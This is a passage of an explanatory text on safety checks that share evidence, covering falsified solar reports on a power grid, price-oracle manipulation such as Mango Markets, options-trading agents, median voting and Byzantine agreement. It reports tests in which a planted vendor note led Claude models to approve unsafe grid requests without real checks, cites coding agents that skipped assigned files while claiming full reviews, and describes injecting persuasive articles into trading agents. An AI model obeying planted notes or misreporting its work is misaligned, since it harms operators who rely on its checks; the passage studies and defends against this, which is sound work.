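The test case is a neighbourhood grid with a lot of solar power. Solar units raise the local voltage when they feed power into the grid, so the operator caps their output on sunny days. The agent asks to lift some of the caps. The gate estimates the present voltages, uses a computer model of the grid to predict how much they would rise, and approves the request if no voltage would exceed 105% of its nominal value.

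Such a grid has few sensors of its own, so the estimate relies on measurements at the substation and a few switches, forecasts of customers' demand that are typically off by 30%, and the solar units' own reports, which arrive through their vendors' cloud services. Attackers may be able to reach those services. The security company Forescout (2025) announced 46 new vulnerabilities in the products of three large makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and cut the farms' communication with grid operators, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. This attack was cruder than falsifying readings, because operators notice lost communication at once.

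The lack of other sensors makes false solar reports very hard to detect. A reading's leverage ℓ is the share of any change in that reading that its fitted value follows. In the three-meter example, lowering the first reading by 3 lowered its fitted value by 2, so ℓ was 2/3, and the remaining third showed up in the residual. Changing one reading by a adds

a²(1 − ℓ)/σ²

to the test statistic, where σ is the meter's standard deviation. In the example this is 9 × ⅓ ÷ 0.25 = 12. In Xia's grid, the median value of 1 − ℓ for the solar units' power readings was 0.010. A change of the same size relative to the meter's error, six standard deviations, would add only 0.36. An attacker there hardly needs the exact form a = Hc, because almost any false solar report passes.

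### Testing the gates

Xia simulated a standard 123-bus test grid with 26 solar units and kept the true grid separate from the operator's model of it. Each of the 1,654 cases is one request to lift the caps on two to five units, under normal conditions or with corrupted data or records. The study is a single-author preprint and simulates one grid at single moments in time.

Xia also placed every request close to the limit. The safe ones would bring the highest voltage to between 104% and 104.95% of nominal, and the unsafe ones to between 105.05% and 106.5%. This makes the test hard and reveals differences between gates, but the results are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, most of which would presumably be further from the limit.

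The attacker controls all of the solar units' reports, knows the operator's model and sees the measurements. The attacker uses a small optimisation to find the false reports that bring the predicted voltage under the limit while increasing the residual as little as possible. Each gate is tested against the most damaging of three versions of this attack.

Xia's own gate reads four customers' electricity meters, which report voltage through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. It follows three rules.

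1. Recompute the safety of the action from the independent readings, instead of checking whether they agree with the estimate.
2. Choose which meters to read, and predict the effect of the action, from quantities that the attacker can't alter.
3. If the records may be wrong, carry out a small part of the action first and compare the response with the prediction.

Under the first rule, the gate approves only if, at each of the four meters,

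measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit.

It also requires the ordinary gate's approval, so it can only add refusals. The next table gives the main results for false solar reports.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with residual test | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
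| Ordinary gate, recomputing from new solar reports | 82% | 18% |
| Independent meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, used to recompute | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, with a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Without an attack, the ordinary gate approved only 3% of unsafe requests. Under attack it approved 95%, and the residual test did almost nothing to stop it. The version of the attack that aimed just under the limit raised the test statistic by a median of 0.9, while triggering an alarm would have required a rise of about 30.

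The 95% and 3.1% figures are based on the 147 unsafe requests in the cases with this attack, and the 22% figure on 148 safe requests, so they are less precise than figures based on the full 1,654 would be. The 95% interval for the 3.1% figure is 1.3% to 7.3%. The difference between the two gates is far larger than this uncertainty.

The new gate refused 22% of safe requests, which is a real drawback, but the refusal rate depends heavily on how close a request would end to the limit. With the recomputed check alone, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit and 1% of those that would end at least 0.75% below it. An operator could therefore reserve the extra check for requests that the ordinary gate approves only narrowly.

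### Why the cheaper remedies failed

Wider margins work badly because an attacker who knows the margin lowers the false voltage by the same amount. The larger error is somewhat easier to detect, but with a 1% margin the gate refused every safe request in the test, because all of them were within 1% of the limit. A margin this wide might be tolerable on a grid where most requests are far from the limit.

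Asking the solar units for their readings again fails because the attacker answers the second query with the same false values. The gate approved 94% of the unsafe requests when it only compared the new reports with the estimate, and 82% when it used them to recompute the voltage. Rereading is quite useful when nobody is attacking, because the units' reports are then true and can expose an error in the records.

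Comparing independent meters with the estimate catches only large differences. Suppose a customer's meter reads 104.2% of nominal, the false estimate for that point is 103.6%, and the model predicts that the action will add 1.3 points. The gap of 0.6 points is about twice the meter's typical error, which is too small to trigger an alarm set to sound only 1% of the time on data that hasn't been manipulated. The estimate gives 104.9% after the action, so a gate that checks only for disagreement approves it. A gate that recomputes the result from the meter reading gets 105.5% and refuses.

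The least obvious failure came from adding the four new readings to the state estimator, which an engineer might try first. The three-meter example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a fourth meter, out of the attacker's reach, also measures x₁ and reads 104. The attacker now lowers the first and third readings by 1.8, so the estimator receives 102.2, 100, 2.2 and 104. It estimates x₁ at 102.9, under the limit of 103. The test statistic is 7.8, below the threshold of 9.21 for two degrees of freedom, so there is no alarm. The gate approves even though the fourth meter correctly reads 104. It would have refused if it had compared that reading directly with the limit.

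The estimator averages the honest meter's reading with the false ones, which in this example undoes 40% of the attacker's shift. In Xia's grid, the estimator weighed the honest meters against solar reports of similar accuracy and very high leverage, and the meters undid a median of 16% of the shift.

To compare the two gates fairly, Xia adjusted both on half of the cases so that each refused 10% of safe requests, then tested them on the other half. In the test, every gate refused 15 to 18% of safe requests instead of 10%. With the same four readings, the direct check approved 8.4% of unsafe requests and the estimator approved 31.9%. With 16 meters, the estimator still approved 15%, about as many as the direct check approved with one meter.

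An estimator can do nearly as well as the direct check if the operator specifies which channel it should give less weight. When Xia multiplied the assumed variance of every solar report by 256, the estimator approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, which was within statistical error of the direct check's rate. It did better than the direct check when the attacker controlled only the reports of the units making the request, because the other units' unaltered reports still provided information. The direct check is easier to audit, since it consists of one inequality per meter, and it takes 0.2 milliseconds rather than 0.18 seconds. It also doesn't require anyone to guess which channel an attacker will take over.

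The choice of meters also matters. The gate ranks them by how much the action would raise the voltage at each one, which depends mainly on the request and the map of the grid. If it ranked them by the estimated voltage after the action, the attacker could lower the estimate at the most dangerous point and keep the gate from reading the meter there. Unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15% under that ranking. Reading more meters catches more unsafe requests but also leads the gate to refuse more safe ones, because each additional meter is another chance for a random error to push a reading over the limit. The full gate approved 19% of unsafe requests with one meter, 3% with four and 0.2% with sixteen, while refusals of safe requests rose from 11% to 37%.

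### The probe

Detecting false records requires a different test. The direct check uses a meter for the present voltage but relies on the operator's model of the grid for the predicted rise, and that model may be wrong even when nobody has attacked it. Grid records are often wrong about which of the three supply wires, or phases, a customer's line connects to, and the model then predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire.

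Xia's gate handles this with a bounded probe. It raises the caps by half the requested amount if the voltage would stay safely under the limit even with a grid response 1.5 times as strong as predicted, and by a quarter otherwise. It reads the same meters before and after the change and compares the observed difference with the prediction. Any constant error in a meter cancels out because it is the same in both readings. Physical watermarking also makes a deliberate change and checks for the expected response, which exposes replayed data.

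Suppose the model predicts a rise of 1.2 points for the whole request, but the true rise would be 1.8. A half step should raise the voltage by 0.6 but actually raises it by 0.9. The random errors of two readings, about 0.1 each, combine to 0.14, so the 0.3 discrepancy is about twice the noise at a single meter. With a quarter step, the discrepancy is only 0.15, which is hard to tell from noise. This is a weakness because the gate has to use the smaller step when the voltage is already close to the limit.

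When the records put a solar unit on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The direct check alone reduced this to 28%, the probe alone to 21%, and both together to 12%. Most of the remaining errors followed a quarter step. The two checks together also refused 30% of the safe requests in these cases. Xia considers these refusals correct because the operator's model was wrong and a human should look at it.

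The customers' meters aren't fully independent here either, because the operator uses the same faulty records to work out which phase each meter is on. But they are independent of what the solar units report, so they help catch falsified reports.

The probe did almost nothing against false solar reports, and unsafe approvals stayed at 94% when the gate used it alone. The attack falsifies the current voltage but leaves the predicted rise nearly correct, so the grid responds to the probe as predicted. The probe itself carries little risk. It never pushed the voltage over the limit when the records were right, and did so in 0.1% of the trials with wrong phase labels.

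### An attack on the new gate

So far the attacker had targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of every gate, including which meters each would read, but not the readings. For each request, the attacker tried 18 candidate attacks against a private simulation and kept the best one. Xia fixed the procedure before running it on 300 new cases, 143 of which were unsafe.

The new gate approved 87% of these unsafe requests. The estimator with the added meters approved 98%, with or without the extra uncertainty assigned to solar reports.

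The attacker had found a false input that the gate still used, which was a unit's reported output. To predict the voltage rise, the model added the requested power to each unit's reported output and capped the sum at the unit's maximum. Suppose a unit with a maximum of 100 kilowatts really produces 20, and the request would release the other 80. If the attacker reports an output of 80, the model predicts an increase of only 20 kilowatts and about a quarter of the true voltage rise. The gate adds this small rise to the present voltage, which the customer's meter reports correctly, and the total stays under the limit. The probe can miss this too. It releases a quarter of the request, or 20 kilowatts, which still fits under the maximum in the model, so the model is wrong only about the full request.

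The repair was to start from the cap that the operator had set, which the operator knows without relying on any report. If the cap was 20, the model adds 80 and gets the right answer whatever the unit reports. In normal operation, this changed the predicted rise by at most 0.004%. This attack is the reason for the second half of Xia's second rule, which is to predict the effect from quantities that the attacker can't alter.

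The best attack on the repaired gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% and 36% for the best attacks on the two versions of the estimator. The 20% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 3.1%, since the repaired gate approved 11% of the new unsafe requests even under the attack designed for the ordinary gate. But adapting the attack did raise the approval rate by 9 percentage points, from 11% to 20%.

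The remaining error comes from the solar inverters, some of which automatically adjust their behaviour as the voltage changes. False readings can make the model overestimate how much the inverters will hold the voltage down. Before the development run, Xia predicted that at least 90% of these attacks would shift the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did. The violations that got through were mostly small. Of the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent, the new gate approved 1.7%, while the estimator with added meters approved 43%.

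The attacker searched only the 18 candidates Xia wrote down, so someone who thinks of others may do better than 20%. The first attack succeeded because one number in the prediction came from the wrong source. A reviewer could have found it by listing every input to the final inequality and checking who can change each one.

### Language models that could check for themselves

These results don't depend on who makes the request. Xia also tested whether three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) would be misled by the false data. The models had tools to run the estimator, predict the effect of an action, list and read customers' meters, try a partial step, and submit a decision. Every tool's output was labelled with the data's source. The test included 50 cases each of normal conditions, false solar reports and wrong phase labels.

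The models did not fail as the ordinary gate does, although Xia had expected them to because their tools gave them the same false estimate. Without being told to verify anything, they read customers' meters in 89 to 100% of episodes, noticed that the readings were above the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. Across two versions of the attack, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. A simple script that accepted the estimate caused one every time.

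*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents noticed an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Xia's agents may have done better because the tools pointed them to a second source and labelled it as independent.

Because the models were cautious, they released only 68 to 76% of the solar power that the requests would have allowed in safe cases under normal conditions. The script that accepted the estimate, with the new gate checking it, released 96%. But this combination caused violations in one or two of 29 unsafe requests under false data and two of 23 under wrong phase labels.

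A note in the request data could also lead an AI system to skip the checks. In some trials, the company that managed the solar units stated in such a note that verification wasn't necessary. Haiku then approved two of the 29 unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all of them at the solar units and none where the grid model predicted the largest rise. Opus ignored the note.

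Writing the verification rules into the prompt gave mixed results. Under false data, no model then approved an unsafe request in full, even with the note, although one partial approval by Opus ended 0.04% over the limit. With wrong phase labels, violations out of 23 fell from 4 to 1 for Haiku but rose from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus. These numbers are too small to prove a change in either direction. A script that followed the written rules exactly caused 6 violations, because rules simple enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests. A model that obeys them may therefore do worse than one using its own judgment.

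Xia applied the new gate to the decisions that the models had made without it. The gate removed seven violations, including all three that the note had caused, and added none. One violation remained, under a wrong phase label. The gate reduced the amount of solar power released by at most 4 points, because the models had already refused most of what it would refuse.

In a final experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate themselves as a tool. In one version, the grid carried out whatever they submitted. In the other, it carried out an approval only if the gate had issued a token for exactly that action. Given the choice, Haiku used the gate in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them, even though the false-data cases included the note.

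Making the gate mandatory therefore changed little for these two models. Of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku caused violations in 10 when the gate was optional and 12 when it was mandatory, and Sonnet in 11 and 14. These differences could be due to chance. Nearly all the violations involved wrong phase labels, and the gate had verified the approval in all but one case, in which its own probe pushed the voltage 0.01% over the limit. The requirement also reduced safe release by 5 points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, but neither drop was statistically significant.

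A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was mandatory, although it then released no power. A mandatory gate protects the operator from an agent that skips the check, so tests with two cooperative models that almost always checked couldn't show much of this benefit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also mentions coding agents that, in 68% of runs, skipped files they had been asked to review. In most of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

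### Shared evidence in ordinary software

Checks that share evidence can fail together even without an attacker, and in systems other than power grids. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, studied agents that restart computing jobs, change access rights or alter databases. Two checks by small language models had to approve each action. The checks could use the same model or different ones, and read the same data source or two independent ones. The faults were accidental, such as two separate interfaces reading from the same old copy of a database.

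| | Both checks read one source | One check reads an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model. When the shared source was out of date, two different models both approved 81.7% of the unsafe actions, but only 7.3% if one of them read the independent source. When every source was faulty, the independent source helped much less, and both models still approved 41.4%. As in Xia's grid, the added safety had a drawback. With two different models, the independent source reduced the share of all tasks completed safely from 40.6% to 27.5%.

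The effect didn't appear on questions about financial tables. One model rejected every answer, right or wrong. The other approved 17% of wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that independent evidence helps a checker only if the checker can interpret it.

A language model may also have the right evidence and misuse it. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) examines models that classify network traffic from the output of several tools, some of them corrupted. When unaided models adopted a corrupted answer, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed, which the corruption controls. Another version of the system also gave the model a trust score. That version adopted the false answer in 307 cases that the system had flagged for closer review. In all of them the score had pointed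 to the true answer, and most of the explanations cited the score as support for the false one. A fixed rule that used the same score never adopted the false answer. This favours a deterministic check for the final comparison, provided the attacker can't alter the source of the number it uses.

Even a true and independent reading can be out of date by the time the system acts. In a test on a real database, Zheng and colleagues had another program change the data between the gate's last check and the action. Every gate that relied only on earlier checks let the same twelve unsafe actions through in 36 episodes. A gate that checked all the conditions inside the same database transaction as the action, so that nothing could happen in between, let none through in 216 episodes across all test conditions. A power grid has no such transaction, and Xia notes that reading customers' meters on demand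 takes minutes, during which the voltage can change.

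## Accurate readings of a manipulated environment

An independent meter exposes false solar reports because the real voltage hasn't changed, but it can't help when someone changes the quantity being measured. For example, a person who holds a lighter under a thermostat can switch off the heating in a cold room, even though the sensor is working correctly. A digital signature wouldn't reveal this because it proves only which sensor sent the reading, and a second sensor in the same spot would give the same reading as the first. People can also alter objects to cause errors in systems that use cameras.

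Lending programs on blockchains are especially exposed to this problem. A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain jointly, and it can run programs that apply fixed rules automatically. A lending program holds depositors' money and lends it to anyone who leaves a token, a tradable digital asset, as collateral. Borrowers are often anonymous, so the collateral is the program's main protection. The program calculates the collateral's value from a price feed, also called an oracle, and lends up to a set share of that value.

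The feed supplies the token's current trading price, but the loan is safe only if the lender could later sell the collateral for more than the debt. An attacker can make the current price differ from that later sale price just by trading.

### How one purchase changes a loan

Many tokens trade in automatic pools. A pool holds tokens and dollars, and anyone can swap one for the other as long as the product of the two amounts stays constant (ignoring fees). The price of a token is the number of dollars in the pool divided by the number of tokens.

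Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $2 million, so the price is $2,000 per token. A buyer pays in another $2 million. The pool now has $4 million, so it must hold 500 tokens to keep the product of tokens and dollars the same, and it gives the buyer the other 500. The new price is $4 million / 500 = $8,000, four times the old price.

A program that lends 75% of the value of its collateral would have lent $150,000 against 100 tokens before the purchase, when each was priced at $2,000. After the purchase, it would lend $600,000 against the same tokens. The feed's reading of $8,000 is the pool's actual price. But once the price returns to $2,000, the collateral is worth $200,000, and the lender loses $400,000 if the borrower never repays.

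Whether this is profitable depends on who trades next. If other traders sell tokens to the pool until the price returns to $2,000, the buyer holds 500 tokens bought for $2 million and now worth $1 million, a loss larger than the $400,000 gain. If the buyer can sell the tokens back before anyone else trades, the manipulation costs only the fees. A blockchain completes all the steps of one transaction before it starts the next, so when a program lends based on the price at that instant, the buyer can buy, borrow and sell back in a single transaction, before other traders can correct the price.

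### What averaging prevents and what it costs

Averaging the price over time gives other traders that chance. If the program averages over 30 periods and the price is $8,000 in one of them, the average is

(29 × 2,000 + 8,000)/30 = $2,200,

and the loan is $165,000. The collateral is still worth more than that, so a borrower who walked away would lose money. The price would have to stay at $8,000 for four of the 30 periods before the loan exceeded $200,000. If other traders corrected the price after each period, the manipulator would lose $1 million every time.

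Very large spikes easily distort an ordinary average. In this pool, spending about $17 million in a single period would raise the price to $182,000 and the 30-period average to $8,000. A geometric average, which averages the logarithms of the prices, would rise only to about $2,325.

The averaged price also lags behind the market price, which is expensive in a real crash. If bad news permanently halves the token's price to $1,000, the average is still $1,800 six periods later, so the program lends $135,000 against 100 tokens worth $100,000. Anyone can buy tokens at $1,000, borrow $1,350 against each and never repay, without manipulating anything. The program lends more than the collateral is worth until 20 periods have passed.

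For new loans, a lender can avoid this by using the lower of the current price and the average. A brief spike then barely raises the amount someone can borrow, and a crash reduces it at once. But lending programs also sell a borrower's collateral when its value falls too close to the debt, and using the lower price there is dangerous because someone could push the price down briefly and buy other people's collateral cheaply. A longer average leads to fewer of these false sales but delays sales when the crash is real.

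### Caps tied to market depth

Even an honest price overstates what a large amount of collateral would bring in a sale. Selling n tokens to the original pool raises

2,000,000 × n/(1,000 + n) dollars.

The lender could recover about $182,000 from the pool for 100 tokens, close to their quoted value of $200,000. For 1,000 tokens, it could recover $1 million, half their quoted value, but the 75% rule would allow a loan of $1.5 million against them. Above 333 tokens, the loan exceeds what the lender could recover, even if nobody has manipulated the price.

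The lender therefore needs a cap that depends on the market's depth, meaning how much people can trade before the price moves substantially. A cap on total lending can also make manipulation unprofitable. If someone multiplies the pool's price by f and other traders then restore it, the manipulator loses

$2 million × (√f + 1/√f − 2).

If the program lends at most C against the token in total, the manipulator gains at most C × (1 − 4/(3f)) by not repaying, because the collateral is really worth only 4/(3f) of the loan. With C at $650,000, the manipulator's loss exceeds the gain for every f. The cap works only with averaging or some other delay, because otherwise the manipulator can reverse the purchase before anyone else trades.

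Such a cap turns away honest borrowers too, and the right size can change quickly because the people who supply a pool's money can withdraw it. An attacker can also manipulate depth. The $2 million purchase doubles the dollars in the pool, so a program that measured depth in dollars would raise its cap just as the pool was being manipulated. Basing the cap on the lowest depth over several days would avoid this.

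### Mango Markets

Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, lost most of its users' deposits on 11 October 2022. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) alleges that a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, opened two anonymous accounts with $5 million in each. He allegedly used one to bet about $19 million that MNGO, the platform's own token, would rise, and the other to take the opposite side. He then allegedly bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed.

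Within half an hour, the price rose from about $0.04 to $0.13 on one exchange, $0.45 on another and $0.91 on the third. The feed averaged them, and the price on Mango reached $0.54. The winning bet was now worth over $200 million on paper. Eisenberg used it as collateral to withdraw $114 million, all that the platform had available to lend. After he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about $0.02. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with the platform and kept about $47 million, according to the CFTC (2023).

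Eisenberg manipulated the price, which was cheap to do because the market was thin. On one of the exchanges, the price rose more than tenfold after he spent just over $75,000. Averaging the feed's three prices gave little protection because he raised them all at once. Using the median instead would have given $0.45, also more than ten times the starting price.

An average over time would have worked much better. If MNGO had stood at $0.54 for half an hour and $0.04 for the rest of a day, its 24-hour average would have been about $0.05. The winning bet would have gained about $5 million and the other account would have lost the same amount, so Eisenberg could have withdrawn no more than he had put in. A depth cap would have stopped the bet itself, which covered over 400 million tokens when the exchange where he spent $75,000 usually traded about 3 million a day.

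US courts have not settled whether this was a crime. In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the first two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that prosecutors could still retry him for commodities fraud and market manipulation.

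The wire-fraud ruling depended on the reading being accurate. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had given a false impression of his collateral by pressing the "borrow" button. The judge answered that "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had stated nothing untrue. He also found no evidence that Mango required borrowers to repay. Prosecutors appealed, and their brief, filed on 22 December 2025, cited Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

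In November 2026 a second New York judge relied on the Eisenberg acquittal when she acquitted two brothers accused of taking $25 million from automated traders. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), which discusses both rulings, mentions no reversal of the Eisenberg decision. But that decision doesn't make everything a program permits lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court did not treat Mango's code as relevant to whether Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges were lawful. The CFTC and the SEC (2023) have also brought civil suits.

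### Bad prices without an attacker

A price feed can also fail without manipulation. On 10 October 2025, during a crash across cryptocurrency markets, a token called USDe fell to about $0.65 on the exchange Binance while staying close to its intended $1 elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market price, so it sold the positions of customers whose collateral was worth much more elsewhere. It later paid about $283 million in compensation to holders of USDe and two other tokens. A thin market and a rule that used only one exchange's price are enough to explain the price, though some traders suspected an attack. Comparing prices from several exchanges would have helped here, unlike at Mango.

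In February 2026, a wrong setting made the lending program Moonwell treat the price of cbETH, a token that represents deposited ether, as dollars when it was in ether. The program therefore valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Other users could repay tiny debts and take the collateral, which left Moonwell with about $1.8 million in unpaid loans. Averaging prices over time would only have delayed this, because the setting made every new price wrong. A check that paused the program after an implausibly large price jump could have caught the error, but such a check can also stop necessary sales in a real crash.

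### True statements that lead to a dangerous order

An attacker can also influence what an agent reads about prices without changing the prices themselves. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, studied language-model agents that trade options. In their main scenario, the attacker can plant text and numbers in the agent's sources but cannot move the market.

Leaving out one part of an options trade can greatly increase the possible loss. A put option gives its holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 a share and buys one at $95. It may have to buy the shares at $100, but it can then sell them at $95. It collects $1 a share for the pair, so it can lose at most (5 − 1) × 100 = $400. Without the second put, and with the same $1 of income, it would lose (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900 if the shares became worthless.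 A call option gives its holder the right to buy shares, and the seller's possible loss has no upper limit unless the seller has shares or another option to cover it.

An article could persuade the agent to drop the second put by truthfully explaining that this protection costs money and usually expires worthless. A text filter that looks for hidden instructions, invented figures or forged sources would find none, and a signature would only confirm who published the article. The agent would also pass a test of whether the attacker had reversed its view of the market, since it is still betting that the shares won't fall.

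Wang and Saxena screened 765 code repositories and found 215 that contained options agents or tools for them. They scored 26 systems: all eight interfaces they found that brokers offer to agents, two academic designs and 16 open-source projects. They checked each system for 18 safeguards and recorded whether code or platform policy enforced each safeguard or it depended on the model following instructions. Twenty-two of the systems could place orders.

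| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Enforces a limit on orders outside the model | 10 of 22 |
| Enforces monitoring with a way to halt trading | 5 of 22 |
| Calculates and enforces a maximum loss before ordering | 4 of 22 |
| Authenticates the sources of its text | 0 of 26 |
| Checks market data against an independent feed | 0 of 26 |
| Can trade without a mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |

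The most common safeguard is a limit on orders, which mostly restricts their size. It does little against the missing put, because an order for one contract is small with or without that protection. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss had such a limit. Human approval has a similar weakness, because a person who sees an order that collects a premium may not notice that the put is missing. Only three systems always required approval.

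Some little-used systems were better protected than the most widely used ones. Six of the eight broker interfaces could incur an unlimited loss, and none enforced more than three safeguards outside the model. Two projects with zero and three stars on GitHub enforced eight each. One of them ran a deterministic risk check first, and the language model could only reject trades that had passed it.

These counts describe documented designs. Wang and Saxena did not attack running agents, and they found no public report of a real loss from an autonomous options agent. One person did the initial scoring, language models helped with later additions and checks, and nobody measured agreement between independent scorers. Nine of the open-source projects were chosen for variety, so the totals aren't estimates for all options agents.

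Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst possible loss from the order itself and refuse the order if that loss is unlimited or above a cap. For the pair of puts, the calculation uses only the two fixed prices and the $1 premium. It gives $400 for the protected order and $9,900 for the unprotected one, whatever the agent has read. A broker with a cap of $1,000 would stop the unprotected order without judging the article.

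This check limits the loss, but an agent can still overpay for an option and lose everything it paid. Many options also trade so rarely that a small order can move the prices the agent reads. Wang and Saxena suggest refusing contracts with too little trading, which applies the same principle as a depth cap on loans. The broker also has to check each part of an order separately, because the agent is unprotected if its sale goes through before its purchase.

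## Redundant sources, voting and shared faults

A gate that relies on a single source fails whenever that source does. Reading several sources limits the harm that a few bad ones can do, and one can prove how many bad sources a given rule for combining them tolerates. However, a single cause that affects many sources at once can push the number of bad sources past that limit.

### The median

Suppose a gate receives 2f + 1 reports of the same quantity, and at most f of them are false. It sorts the reports and uses the middle one, the median, which has f reports on each side. At least f + 1 reports are honest, and only f can be below the median, so the median can't be higher than every honest report. By the same argument, it can't be lower than every honest report. It therefore stays within the range of the honest reports, whatever the values of the false ones.

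If four of seven sources honestly report 99, 101, 102 and 103, and the other three falsely report 50, the median is 99 and the average is about 79. If four of the seven report 50, the median drops to 50.

Three lies can still help the attacker by pulling the median down to the lowest honest report, though no further. Suppose the limit is 100 and the median of the four honest reports is 101.5. On those reports alone, the gate would refuse. Adding the lies lowers the median to 99, and the gate approves even though three of the four honest sources put the value over the limit. The gate therefore still needs a margin to cover the ordinary error in the lowest honest report.

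A gate can also count how many of the n reports are under the limit and approve if at least k are. An unsafe approval requires k reports that are wrongly under the limit, and a wrongful refusal requires n − k + 1 that are wrongly over it. With seven sources, k = 4 gives the same decisions as the median and tolerates three errors in either direction. With k = 6, an unsafe approval requires six wrong reports, but two are enough to block a safe action. With k = 7, one source can block every approval.

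### When several machines must agree

The median protects a single gate that reads every source. If two gates read the same seven sources, the faulty sources can report 50 to one gate and 150 to the other. The first gate then gets a median of 99 and approves, while the second gets 103 and refuses. Both medians are within the range of the correct sources' readings, but the disagreement is a serious problem if the gates keep copies of the same ledger.

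The machines therefore have to agree on what each source said. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that agreement requires at least 3f + 1 participants when f of them may send anything to anyone and messages are unsigned. Lamport's later story about treacherous Byzantine generals gave the problem its name, Byzantine agreement.

Three participants aren't enough to cope with one liar. Suppose A tells B "approve", and C tells B that A said "refuse". Either A told them different things or C is lying about what A said. B receives the same messages in both cases, so B can't tell which of them is lying. B has to follow A if A is honest, so B must approve in both cases. By the same reasoning, C must follow whatever A told C. A lying A can then make B and C do different things by telling B to approve and C to refuse.

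With four participants, one more round of messages solves this. A sends its decision to B, C and D, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of the three values it now has. If A is honest and D lies, B has the correct value from both A and C. If A lies, the other three honestly exchange what they heard, so they all have the same three values and reach the same decision.

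Signatures help because C can no longer invent a message from A. But if messages can be late by an unknown amount, agreement still takes at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars, because nobody can tell whether a silent participant is lying or has a slow connection. This follows from conditions that He and Yu (2026) use in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. Suppose a decision needs q signatures from N participants. The f liars may never answer, so q can be at most N − f. Two contradictory decisions would share at least 2q − N signers. If that number is greater than f, at least one of them is honest and would not have signed both. Together, these conditions give N > 3f. With four participants and one possible liar, a decision needs three signatures.

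### Sensors that measure different things

A factory's sensors usually measure different quantities that affect one another, so an operator can't just take the median of their readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012; journal version 2014) studies how many attacked sensors the operator can tolerate. It assumes that the operator knows how the system changes over time and watches the readings for several steps. An attacker controls q sensors and can make them report anything.

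An attacker who can alter q sensors can hide which of two states the system is in if at most 2q sensors would read differently between them. In the first state, he changes half of the differing readings to match the second state. In the second, he changes the other half to match the first. The operator gets the same readings either way. Exact recovery therefore requires that, for every pair of possible states, more than 2q sensors read differently at some point during the observation.

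This condition is also sufficient. The true state fits the readings of all but at most q sensors. If another state did too, the two states would differ at no more than 2q sensors, which the condition rules out. Two states cannot differ at more sensors than there are, so the condition can hold only if fewer than half of the sensors are attacked.

Engineers call a system observable if its readings over time determine its state. To guarantee that an operator can recover the state with q sensors under attack, the system must stay observable after the removal of any 2q sensors. This condition can fail even when fewer than half the sensors are under attack. Suppose three gauges measure the water level in one tank and two measure the level in another. If an attacker controls one of the second tank's gauges, the operator sees two different levels for that tank and can't tell which is right, although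 only one sensor in five is false. If the second tank drains into the first at a rate that depends on the second tank's level, the operator can also work out that level from the first tank's readings over time, and can recover both levels with any one sensor under attack.

The same limit applies to the three power meters that measured x₁, x₂ and their difference. Any two different states produce different readings on at least two of these meters. Without noise, this is enough to detect one false reading, but not to identify which meter gave it.

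These results assume exact readings and an exact model. Finding the attacked sensors can also take a lot of computation. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sensors out of 100, so an operator can't simply try them all.

### Qantas Flight 72

Airliners carry redundant sensors and computers, but the rules that combine them can still fail. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet twice pitched down without a command from the pilots. The pitch-downs injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces them to false data from one of three identical units.

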